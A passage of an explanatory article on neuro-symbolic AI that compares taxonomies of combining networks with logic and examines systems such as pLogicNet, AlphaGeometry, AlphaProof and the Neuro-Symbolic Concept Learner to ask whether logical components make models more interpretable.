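# Neuro-symbolic learning: three ways to combine neural networks with logic, and whether logical constraints make models more interpretable

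## Neural networks, symbolic systems and three ways to combine them

Neuro-symbolic learning combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. In a typical design for a self-driving car, a network turns a camera image into symbols such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and a written rule turns those symbols into the decision to stop. Work on such hybrids goes back at least to the 1990s and picked up again in the late 2010s, after deep learning had made networks good at handling images and text.

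Advocates of the field say hybrids should reason faster than purely symbolic programs, cope better than pure networks with situations missing from the training data, and be easier for people to understand. The last claim matters to anyone who has to trust or correct such a system, but it is the hardest to check, partly because "easier to understand" has more than one meaning.

### What a neural network learns

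A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, takes the pixels of an image and computes ten scores. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into ten positive numbers that sum to one and can be treated as the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are no use for identifying the digit.

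Training uses examples that pair an input with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from that answer. For classification the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.7 for the right digit costs about 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Gradient descent then changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

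new weights = old weights − λ × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient contains one slope for each weight, and the learning rate, λ, sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes by working backward from the loss through the network's layers.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) notes that the gradient used in this procedure exists only if every part of the network is differentiable, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in a probability. A logic program can still be part of the training loop, even though its truth values can't shift gradually from true to false. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misconception that the symbolic part must itself be differentiable, because training only requires that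 a usable signal reach the weights.

### What a symbolic system does

A symbolic system starts from facts and rules that a person can write down. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024), in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use a small program about a burglar alarm. Two of its facts are that there is a burglary and that Mary hears alarms. Its rules include these:

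- There is an alarm if there is a burglary.
- There is an alarm if there is an earthquake.
- Mary calls if there is an alarm and Mary hears it.

A user then asks whether Mary calls, and the program works backwards from that query. Mary calls if two conditions hold. The second is a fact, and the first follows from the burglary. These steps form a proof, and each step is a rule that somebody wrote.

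One can also read the same rules as constraints, or conditions that any description of the world must satisfy. A world with a burglary and no alarm breaks the first rule, so the constraint excludes it. According to Marra and colleagues, designers who use rules to construct proofs tend to build the network's structure from the proof, while those who treat rules as constraints tend to turn them into a loss function.

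### Why the two looked complementary

The taxonomy that organises much of this subject comes from *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The survey describes symbolic systems as easy to interpret and good at generalising, but slow at reasoning, sensitive to noise and poor at handling images and free text. Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. For example, the rules of addition work for numbers of any length but cannot be applied to a photograph of a smudged 7. A neural network can read the 7, but a person would not recognise any arithmetic in its weights.

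Yu and colleagues' claim that neural systems lack effective reasoning ability no longer fairly describes large models. The case for combining them with symbolic systems now depends less on making up for weak reasoning and more on letting people check the results. Symbolic tools are still used in systems such as AlphaProof, which pairs a network that proposes mathematical proofs with formal verification. Marra and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe solvers and proof checkers as already central to developing frontier models, both as tools and as sources of training signal. They see the further value of hybrids mainly in efficiency, enforceable constraints, certification and meaningful explanations.

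### The running example: adding handwritten digits

Much of the research uses one small task. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In MNIST addition the system receives two of these images, say a 4 and a 5, and the training data contain only their sum, 9. Nobody labels the individual images. The designer supplies the rule of addition in advance, which Manhaeve and colleagues write in one line of a logic program:

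`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.`

This rule means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z equals N1 plus N2. A neural network only has to learn `digit`, the step from image to number.

In the field's vocabulary, the digits in this task are the concepts, which are discrete properties with human-readable names that a network predicts from raw input. The network that predicts them is the concept extractor, the sum is the label, and the rule of addition is the prior knowledge. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that training is usually done without concept labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive.

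Some sums narrow down the digits more than others. There are 100 possible pairs of digits but only 19 possible sums. A sum of 0 means both digits are 0, while ten different pairs add up to 9. The system has to combine information from many sums to work out the digits.

An ordinary network could learn to predict the sum directly, as a choice among 19 classes. One clear advantage of the hybrid over that approach is that its trained digit reader also works for longer numbers, without further training, once someone supplies the rule for carrying. Researchers still use addition of longer numbers as a test. The experiments in *DeepProofLog* (2025) build pairs of N-digit numbers and use each of the 60,000 training images only once, so the number of training examples falls from 30,000 for single digits to 7,500 for four-digit numbers.

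MNIST addition is still a toy problem. Its rule is exact and complete, and each concept has only ten possible values. Few real problems have either property, so success on MNIST addition is weak evidence about tasks where the rules are partial or wrong.

### Three patterns of combination

Yu and colleagues define the general goal as a function F that maps data x and symbols s to the right answer y. This definition covers almost anything, but their taxonomy is more informative because it distinguishes three ways to combine x and s.

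In **learning for reasoning**, the neural network runs first and a symbolic reasoner uses its output to produce the answer. The network can either narrow the reasoner's search, so that it finds a solution sooner, or turn raw data into symbols that the reasoner can use. For addition, an engineer could train a network to read digits, using labelled examples, and then pass its output to a program that adds them.

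**Reasoning for learning** makes the network the main actor, and the rules help to train it. Yu and colleagues call this arrangement parallel, since data and rules act on the same weights together. A common recipe adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + μ × (penalty for breaking the rules)

where μ sets how much the rules count. A network for addition might output two digits and a sum, and pay a penalty whenever the three disagree. In a second family of methods, engineers transfer knowledge from a graph of related categories into a classifier, which helps with categories that have few or no training images.

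In **learning-reasoning**, the network and the reasoner alternate, each passing information to the other. The network predicts the digits, the reasoner finds which digit pairs fit the known sum, and the result goes back to the network as a training signal. In DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins networks to probabilistic logic, that signal is a gradient. In abductive learning, it is a set of corrected digits, inferred as an explanation for the known sum.

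The differences are plainer if one separates training from use.

| Pattern | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning for reasoning | The network learns to serve the reasoner; feedback from the reasoner is optional | Network → symbols → reasoner → answer |
| Reasoning for learning | Data and rules both shape the loss, and so the weights | Network → answer |
| Learning-reasoning | Network → reasoner → network, repeatedly | Network → symbols → reasoner → answer |

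The first and third rows have the same right-hand column, and these two categories can overlap. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures. One network describes the objects, another translates the question into a small program, and a symbolic executor runs the program on the description. Yu and colleagues file it under learning for reasoning, but they also describe it as learning visual concepts, words and sentence parsing jointly, without direct supervision of any of them. The training signal therefore has to come back through the executed program, so the system fits equally well under learning-reasoning.

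A system's training algorithm does not determine its category either. pLogicNet, which fills in missing facts in large databases of relations, and BPGR, which detects relationships between objects in images, both alternate between inference and learning using variational expectation-maximisation. Yu and colleagues classify pLogicNet as learning for reasoning and BPGR as learning-reasoning.

The middle row is easier to distinguish because its systems use the rules only during training. Marra and colleagues think this makes the systems harder to control and interpret, because a network with logic only in its loss learns to satisfy the rules approximately, and the knowledge is hidden in its weights. When the logic is part of the model's structure, a designer controls where it applies and can change a rule later without retraining. However, systems with logic only in the loss often scale much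 better, especially when in use.

### Rival schemes

Other researchers cut the field differently. The 2024 survey by Marra and colleagues drops the boxes and scores each system on seven dimensions, among them the kind of logic, whether the system learns the rules or only their parameters, and whether it reasons by proofs or by constraints. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types, which Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe roughly as follows:

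- Symbols go into a network and symbols come out, as in machine translation.
- A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as when a game engine asks a network to evaluate a position.
- A network feeds its output to a symbolic stage.
- Rules enter the training of a network.
- A fixed symbolic schema constrains what a network can predict.
- A network contains explicit reasoning steps in its architecture.

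Learning for reasoning covers most of the second and third types, and reasoning for learning is close to the fourth. The first type is broad enough to include any language model. None of the six types is defined by feedback between the neural and symbolic parts, as learning-reasoning is.

Mättas, Järv and Tammet, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, instead classify the interface between the neural and symbolic parts. They use nine codes, I0 to I8, and one system can have several. Two of their decisions improve on the three-pattern scheme. They give a separate code to rules that restrict a model's outputs while it is in use, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions, because these rules don't clearly fit any of the three patterns. They also count a language model's calls to outside tools as neuro-symbolic only if the model produces something like a formal query or program that a symbolic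 component then runs or checks.

The two surveys classify some systems differently. Mättas and colleagues classify pLogicNet as a two-way loop, while Yu and colleagues classify it as serial. Mättas and colleagues describe DeepProbLog as a symbolic solver that calls a neural network, while Yu and colleagues use it as their main example of two-way exchange. Since the surveys can disagree about a system's label, we shouldn't infer its interpretability from that label. The three patterns are still a good starting point because they direct attention to what passes between the neural and symbolic parts.

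### The claims to test

Yu and colleagues say that neuro-symbolic systems excel in efficiency, generalisation and interpretability. They consider the hybrids more efficient than purely symbolic programs because networks can shorten a symbolic search. They also say that hybrids generalise better than pure networks, mainly because rules supplement the training data, and are easier to interpret because their chains of reasoning can be traced. They call these hybrids "gray-box" systems. A single system may not have all three advantages. Adding a reasoner to a plain network can make training much slower because, as Marra and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, probabilistic methods may have to reason repeatedly over an explosively growing number of symbol combinations.

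Researchers in this field also usually test whether a hybrid performs better, but they often claim that it is easier to understand without testing this. Mättas and colleagues tag each result they review according to whether the original paper measured a benefit, proved it formally, merely claimed it or did not evaluate it. The tags in their tables add up to 127 "measured" out of 140 for performance, but only 41 out of 83 for understandability, where another 29 are "claimed". A paper can carry several tags, so these are not counts of papers, but the gap is large.

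### Three questions inside "interpretable"

Some of those assertions treat symbolic systems as interpretable by definition. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026), for example, describes the representations in a symbolic system as "human-understandable by construction". Whether that is right depends on which of three questions one is asking.

In MNIST addition, a person can read the intermediate steps if the symbolic reasoner still runs when the model is used. The trace is then "first digit 4, second digit 5, sum 9". A network trained with a rule penalty may offer no such trace, though a designer can make it output the digits as well. Length also matters, since a proof with a million steps is explicit but too long for a person to read. Marra and colleagues regard hybrids as typically interpretable by design only on two conditions, one of which is that the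 symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that the model performed. Mättas and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. A fluent justification that a language model writes after answering may have little to do with how it reached the answer. A symbolic trace is more faithful, since the program did add 4 and 5, but it covers only the symbolic part of the system. It doesn't explain why the network read the first image as a 4. Explaining that takes other methods, such as tracing the circuits inside the network.

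The symbols in a hybrid system may not mean what their names say. This is the problem of symbol grounding, the link between a symbol in the system and the thing in the world that it should denote. Programmers usually choose what a symbol means when they name it, but in a hybrid, training determines the meaning. Marconato and colleagues imagine an addition program with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, and observe that a trained model might use them the wrong way round. Shown a 4 and a 5, it would report "left 5, right 4, sum 9". This trace is readable and faithful to the addition that the program carried out, but it misdescribes the images. The sum can't reveal the error, because addition gives the same result in either order. If the same digit reader were reused for subtraction, the program would return 1 instead of −1. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning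 shortcut" for a solution that produces correct labels from wrong concepts.

The three questions need different evidence. Inspecting the design is usually enough to answer the first. The second needs separate answers for the symbolic part and the network. The third requires comparing the predicted concepts with what is in the images, since accuracy on the final labels does not help answer it.

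## Learning for reasoning: networks that guide a symbolic search

Symbolic reasoning is slow mainly because the number of possible sequences of steps multiplies with each step. If a prover has ten possible steps at every point and the proof is ten steps long, there are ten billion sequences to try, and almost all of them fail. A network trained on many proofs can rank the possible steps at each point. If the right step is always among its top two, only 1,024 sequences remain.

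Yu and colleagues call the network in such systems an "accelerator", a term that covers two rather different jobs. In a theorem prover, the network only proposes steps and a symbolic program checks whether they are valid, so a bad proposal wastes time but shouldn't lead to a false theorem. In systems that fill gaps in databases, the network's estimate replaces part of the reasoning, so its errors can affect the answer.

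### Filling gaps in a database of facts

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form (Newton, born in, UK). Such databases are always incomplete. FB15k-237, a standard test set, covers 14,541 entities and 237 relations, which makes about 50 billion facts possible. Its training portion lists 272,115 of them, and the task is to predict which of the others are true.

Rules can help, but few of them hold without exception. Qu and Tang (2019), in *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning*, give the example "whoever was born in a country lives there", which they count as true of Newton and false of Einstein. A Markov logic network deals with this by giving each rule a weight. It then assigns a probability to every possible world, meaning every complete list of which facts are true and which are false:

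p(world) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

w₁ is the weight of the first rule, and n₁ is the number of its instances that hold in that world. Z is the sum of the exponential term over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the birth rule is the only rule, its weight is 2, and the database records Einstein's birth in Germany. A world in which he lives in Germany satisfies the rule and scores e², or about 7.4, while a world in which he does not live there breaks the rule and scores 1. The probability that he lives in Germany is therefore 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. If the data contained many emigrants, training would lower the weight, and at a weight of zero the probability would be 0.5.

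The difficulty is Z. With n unknown facts there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and even listing the instances of one rule is expensive, since a rule that mentions three entities has about three trillion instances in FB15k-237. pLogicNet, the system that Qu and Tang built, avoids the exact calculation by training a network to approximate it. The method, variational expectation-maximisation, rests on an inequality:

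log p(known facts) ≥ E_q[log p(known, unknown) − log q(unknown)]

The distribution q is the network's guess about the unknown facts, and E_q is the average over that guess. The network treats each unknown fact as independent of the others, which makes q cheap to compute. The closer q comes to the correct distribution, the closer the two sides are. Training alternates between two steps:

1. In the E-step, the rule weights stay fixed and the network changes. The rules give each unknown fact a probability, based on the facts that share a rule instance with it. Where one of those neighbouring facts is itself unknown, the program fills it in with a sample from the network. Facts that score above a threshold become positive training examples for the network, and the rest become negative ones.
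2. In the M-step, the network stays fixed and the rule weights change. The network's probabilities stand in for the missing facts, and each weight moves up or down according to the gap between those probabilities and the ones that the rules gave.

pLogicNet finds its candidate rules by brute-force search through the known facts. Its network is by default TransE, an older model that represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, and scores a fact by how close "head plus relation" comes to "tail".

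On FB15k, an older version of the test set, the rules alone ranked the correct entity first in 21.0% of cases, TransE alone in 64.5%, and the combination in 81.2%. On FB15k-237, the combination scored 23.7% against TransE's 22.9%, so the rules added almost nothing. Much of the gain on FB15k came from rules about inverse relations, such as "husband of" and "wife of", and the makers of FB15k-237 had removed such easy pairs. Rules of this form help when the data contain regularities they can express, but these results don't show that logic improves prediction in general.

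pLogicNet's answers are only partly traceable. The final score for a fact adds the network's probability to a multiple of the rules' probability. On WN18RR, a database of relations between words, the trained network alone put the right answer first 1.5% of the time, and adding the rules' score raised this to 39.8%. A user could look up which rules were responsible. For a fact that no rule reaches, however, Qu and Tang replace the rules' score with a constant, and the ranking depends entirely on the network's lists of numbers.

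*Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces ExpressGNN, which changes the network to a graph neural network. This computes each entity's representation from its neighbours in the database, using the same weights for every entity. It can't tell apart some entities that the rules treat differently, so ExpressGNN adds a few adjustable numbers for each entity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also train it on small random batches of rule instances.

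This made inference much faster. On one part of a database about university departments, ExpressGNN took 14 minutes, the fastest older method took 135 minutes, and one classic sampling method had not finished after 24 hours. Accuracy there was poor for every method. On four smaller sets of artificial family trees, the best older method scored a perfect 1 and ExpressGNN scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On the fifth and largest set, the older method ran out of memory, while ExpressGNN scored 0.99.

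ExpressGNN also did better than pLogicNet on FB15k-237, ranking the correct entity in its top ten 60.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% for pLogicNet and 53.1% for the best purely neural model tested. When the test used only relations missing from the training data, ExpressGNN scored 29.6% and none of the other models exceeded 2.7%. This is better evidence for the value of the rules, because the other models had almost no information about those relations.

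### Learning the rules themselves

Instead of writing the rules for FB15k-237 by hand, Zhang and colleagues took them from Neural LP, one of a family of programs that learn rules by gradient descent. Inductive logic programming, the traditional way to learn rules, searches discrete combinations of conditions for a rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. The number of combinations again grows very quickly, and one mislabelled example can rule out the correct rule.

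∂ILP, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2018, makes this search differentiable. A template generates the candidate rules, and each gets an adjustable weight. The program applies all the candidates to the known facts, blends their conclusions according to the weights, and compares the result with the labels.

Suppose that the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cai's parent, and that the program has to learn "grandparent". Take three candidates for "X is a grandparent of Y":

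- X is a parent of Y.
- Y is a parent of X.
- X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y.

With equal weights, the program gives "Ann is a grandparent of Cai" a truth value of only one third, because only the last candidate supports it. The label says that the statement is true, so gradient descent raises that candidate's weight. The negative example "Ann is not a grandparent of Bob" lowers the weight of the first candidate. When training ends, the program prints the winner:

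`grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

Anyone can read this rule, check it against new families or delete it. ∂ILP can also learn from noisy data, as Yu and colleagues note, because a wrong label shifts the weights only slightly. But it can't find a rule that its template doesn't generate.

NLIL, which Yuan Yang and Le Song published in 2020, allows more complicated rules. It represents each relation as a matrix, so following a chain of relations becomes matrix multiplication. For example, multiplying the vector for Ann by the "parent" matrix twice gives the vector for Cai. Earlier learners of this kind were mostly limited to such chains, but NLIL can also learn branching rules, such as "X is a car if X has a wheel and X has a window", and can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, selects which relations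 to combine.

These learners produce output that is easier to read than anything inside pLogicNet's network, but if the weight remains spread over several candidates, a printed rule is only an approximation.

### AlphaGeometry: a network proposes, an engine deduces

Geometry problems show the division of labour most clearly. A standard proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C adds a point that the problem doesn't mention. If D is the midpoint of BC, the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The steps after choosing D are routine, but the choice is hard to automate because there are infinitely many ways to add points to a diagram.

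AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, splits the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine first derives everything it can from the problem, using geometric rules and linear algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. If it doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes one construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC", and the engine runs again with the new point. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal or the system hits its limit. In each round, the system keeps up to 512 promising sets of constructions.

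Very few human proofs exist in a form the engine can use, so Trinh and colleagues had the engine produce the training data. It derived facts from nearly a billion random starting configurations and traced each fact back to the steps needed to prove it. Some proofs used points that didn't appear in the statement being proved, and those points became examples of useful constructions. The process produced 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used such points.

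The test used 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world competition for school students. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with GPT-4 proposing the constructions, 18 with human-written heuristics, and 25 with the trained language model. Training on proofs without constructions also helped, as a model that skipped this stage solved only 21. Trinh and colleagues take this to mean that good constructions depend on what the engine can do alone. Reducing the search from 512 candidates to 8 also lowered the total to 21.

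The successor system, AlphaGeometry2, gives the language model a list of what the engine has already derived. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solved 42 of 50 IMO problems. The engine alone could solve 16 of them. The language model is not reliable by itself. On 26 problems that need constructions, taking only the model's first choice solved two, and sampling 32 options without a search tree solved nine.

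### How far symbolic solvers get without a network

Later work on purely symbolic solvers weakens the conclusion, suggested by these figures, that the network is indispensable. The first challenge came from Wu's method, a procedure from the 1970s that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues solved 15 with it, and 21 when they combined it with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

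A more serious challenge is HAGeo, which has no neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. It solved 25 problems when it added points at random, and 28 when it favoured points that looked significant in a numerical drawing of the diagram, such as a midpoint that happens to fall on an existing circle.

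| Method | Network? | Solved out of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with human-written heuristics | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with Wu's method | No | 21 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Average human gold medallist | – | 25.9 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
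| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

Thirty problems are too few to separate the top systems, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 more, most of them harder. With a similar time limit on the same 64-core machine, HAGeo solved 263, random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177. The results don't give a fair comparison of networks and heuristics, because HAGeo has the faster engine and AlphaGeometry had to search much more narrowly than in its original test to fit the time limit. Random points and heuristics can be compared more fairly because both used the same engine, and the difference between them shows that well-chosen points matter. None of the papers in this group tested a neural proposer and HAGeo's heuristics on the same engine.

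The strongest evidence that the network helps comes from the hardest problems. TongGeometry, another neural system, also solved all 30 problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that a second network, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, was instrumental in solving the two hardest. Still, AlphaGeometry's original results seem to overstate the network's contribution, since a faster engine and some random guessing achieved the same score.

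### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

Plane geometry is unusual because an engine can finish most of a proof unaided. For the rest of mathematics, systems rely on proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A user builds a proof with commands called tactics. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the tactic `intro P Q h` names the assumption h, and `simp [h]` uses it to finish. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. At the end, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the whole proof.

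AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, treats proving a theorem as a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A trained network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, then outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches with the best estimates. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

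AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next word or symbol in a large body of code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Hubert and colleagues next used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned from the results. Mistranslated problems were still usable for training because they were valid formal statements. For very hard problems, the system generates variants of the target problem and trains on those before trying again.

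Lean's kernel checks proofs but doesn't search for them, so AlphaProof has no figure comparable to the 14 problems that the geometry engine solved alone. The closest thing to an ablation compares the network at different stages of training. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, and early versions didn't reach that rate even with far more search. The learned ranking of steps is therefore mostly responsible for narrowing the search. More computation still helps. The success rate on those problems rose from 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips to 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days. The system solved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

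At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Their conditions were easier than the human contestants' because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution.

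In other provers, a language model writes out the formal proof. Hubert and colleagues mention that Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mix explanations in ordinary language with the formal steps. They report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and that AlphaProof's largest run solved 56.1%, though they did not match the computing budgets. Marra and colleagues also mention agents that combine a language model with a Lean-based checker. They treat these agents and AlphaProof as instances of the same architecture, in which a symbolic program verifies what a network generates.

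Language models can now solve olympiad problems without a symbolic checker. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at that year's IMO, with models that solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Chervonyi and colleagues had already found that their language models could write full geometry proofs without the symbolic engine. The case for the symbolic half now rests less on finding the answer than on verifying it. Someone has to grade a proof in English, and Hubert and colleagues regard reliable machine checking of such proofs as an open problem. Lean can check a formal proof without a human grader, which matters most when the proof is too long for a person to check.

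### Reading and checking the proofs

AlphaGeometry's proofs are lists of short statements, each listed with the earlier statements it follows from. Trinh and colleagues turned them into English with a simple template and gave the solutions for two years of the IMO to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. The proofs are not elegant. The engine has fewer tools than a trained human, and its proofs were exceptionally long for the three solved problems that contestants had found hardest.

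A solver can also be entirely symbolic and still unreadable, which counts against the idea that symbolic representations are inherently understandable. Wu's method can in principle decide all 30 test problems, but it works by transforming large polynomials and doesn't produce a proof that a person can follow.

Readable steps make mistakes easier to find. Duan and colleagues checked AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs and found one that was wrong. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step had established. They suspect a programming error. AlphaGeometry was vulnerable to this because the same engine derives and checks each step. Lean separates the two jobs. Its kernel rechecks the proof that a tactic produces, so the tactic itself can be complicated or unreliable.

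The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what the user intended. A mistranslation that is harmless in training would lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement when the system is in use. So a person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, though not the proof.

The network outputs only a tactic and its estimates, so nobody can read why it proposed a step. Hubert and colleagues illustrate tactics with `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is the key move in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes, since p has to be larger than n. Lean can confirm everything that follows from this choice, but the network would give no reason for it. A valid proof isn't evidence that there was a good reason, since HAGeo's random points also led to valid proofs.

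## Learning for reasoning: networks that turn images and text into symbols

A theorem prover works on problems that are already in symbols. For photographs and ordinary sentences, a network can produce the symbols, and a program then computes the answer from them. Yu and colleagues count this as learning for reasoning too. The network's mistakes matter more here than in theorem proving, where Lean rejects an invalid proof step. If the network labels a metal cylinder "rubber", the program can't check the picture, so it reasons correctly from a false premise.

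### A question about coloured blocks

The classic test for such systems is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a collection of 100,000 computer-generated pictures with about a million questions. Each picture contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, comes in one of two sizes and eight colours, and is made of shiny metal or matte rubber. Every question comes with a small program that gives the right answer when it runs on a correct description of the scene.

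Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, use this example: what colour is the cube to the right of the red matte object? Suppose that the picture shows a red rubber sphere on the left, a green metal cube in the middle and a blue metal cylinder on the right. Their system answers in four stages:

1. **Object detection.** A pretrained network draws a box around each object. Another network turns each box, together with the whole picture, into a list of numbers. The whole picture matters because size and position are relative.
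2. **Concept classification.** Each concept, such as "cube", is also a list of numbers, which the system learns. A small network extracts the shape information from an object's numbers, and the system measures how similar the result is to "cube". The probability that the object is a cube is σ((similarity − γ)/τ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. Colour, material and size work the same way, and the system classifies relations such as "right of" for pairs of objects.
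3. **Translation.** A third network turns the question into a program, using a fixed list of 13 operations. Here the program is `Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red Matte, Scene))))`.
4. **Execution.** The program runs from the innermost bracket outwards. At each step, every object has a score between 0 and 1 for being in the current selection.

With invented but realistic probabilities, the execution looks like this:

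| Step | Red sphere | Green cube | Blue cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Scene`: start with everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Filter`: keep red matte objects | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| `Relate`: move to whatever is right of that | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `Filter`: keep cubes | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

`Filter` takes the smaller of the object's current score and its probability of having the concept. `Query` then returns the colour of the remaining object, which is green.

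### Learning "red" without labels for red

The system learns to recognise red objects from pictures paired with questions and answers, without colour labels for the objects. If a picture contains one cube and the answer to "what colour is the cube?" is "red", training moves the numbers that represent the cube's colour closer to the numbers that represent "red", and vice versa. This works because every operation in the executor is differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the answer back through the program to the networks that process the picture.

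The choice of program is discrete, so the translator needs a different training method. It samples a program, and if the answer is right, training makes that program more likely. A wrong program can also give the right answer by luck, for example when the red object left of the sphere is also the red object left of the cube. Over many pictures, the wrong program gives some wrong answers, so training favors the right one. The trained translator was right more than 99.9% of the time.

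The order of the training examples was essential. Mao and colleagues began with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, then added questions about relations, and later used the full set. When they started with crowded scenes, the system never interpreted images better than chance.

The system still used some labels, because its object detector had trained on 4,000 CLEVR-style pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. Hand-written rules also picked out the concept words in each question, and the designers supplied all 13 operations.

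The system answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly after training on 5,000 pictures, about 7% of the training set. Two leading neural models of the time, MAC and TbD, scored 67.3% and 54.2% with a tenth of the training set, although both reached about 99% with all of it. Mao and colleagues say the neural models needed more pictures because they had to learn operations such as counting, which the Concept Learner's designers had programmed into it.

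These results are now mainly of historical interest. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of visual tests, describes many models as nearly perfect on CLEVR but much worse on a variant called CoGenT. In CoGenT's training pictures, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always one of the other four colours. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. The Concept Learner scored 98.9% on the swapped pictures, but only because Mao and colleagues had trained its attribute networks beforehand and frozen them. When it learned its concepts directly from CoGenT's training pictures, it used colour to tell the shapes apart, so its concept of a cube depended partly on colour.

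Johnson and colleagues had warned that a system with hand-crafted knowledge of CLEVR might do well on it and fail elsewhere. The Concept Learner has some of that knowledge, since its operations closely match the functions used to write the questions. It did about as well as a simple neural baseline on a set of everyday photographs.

### Using a pretrained model to read the input

A foundation model is a large network already trained on very broad data, such as much of the internet. Engineers can ask such a model to supply the symbols instead of training a network for the task. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) calls this neuro-symbolic prompting.

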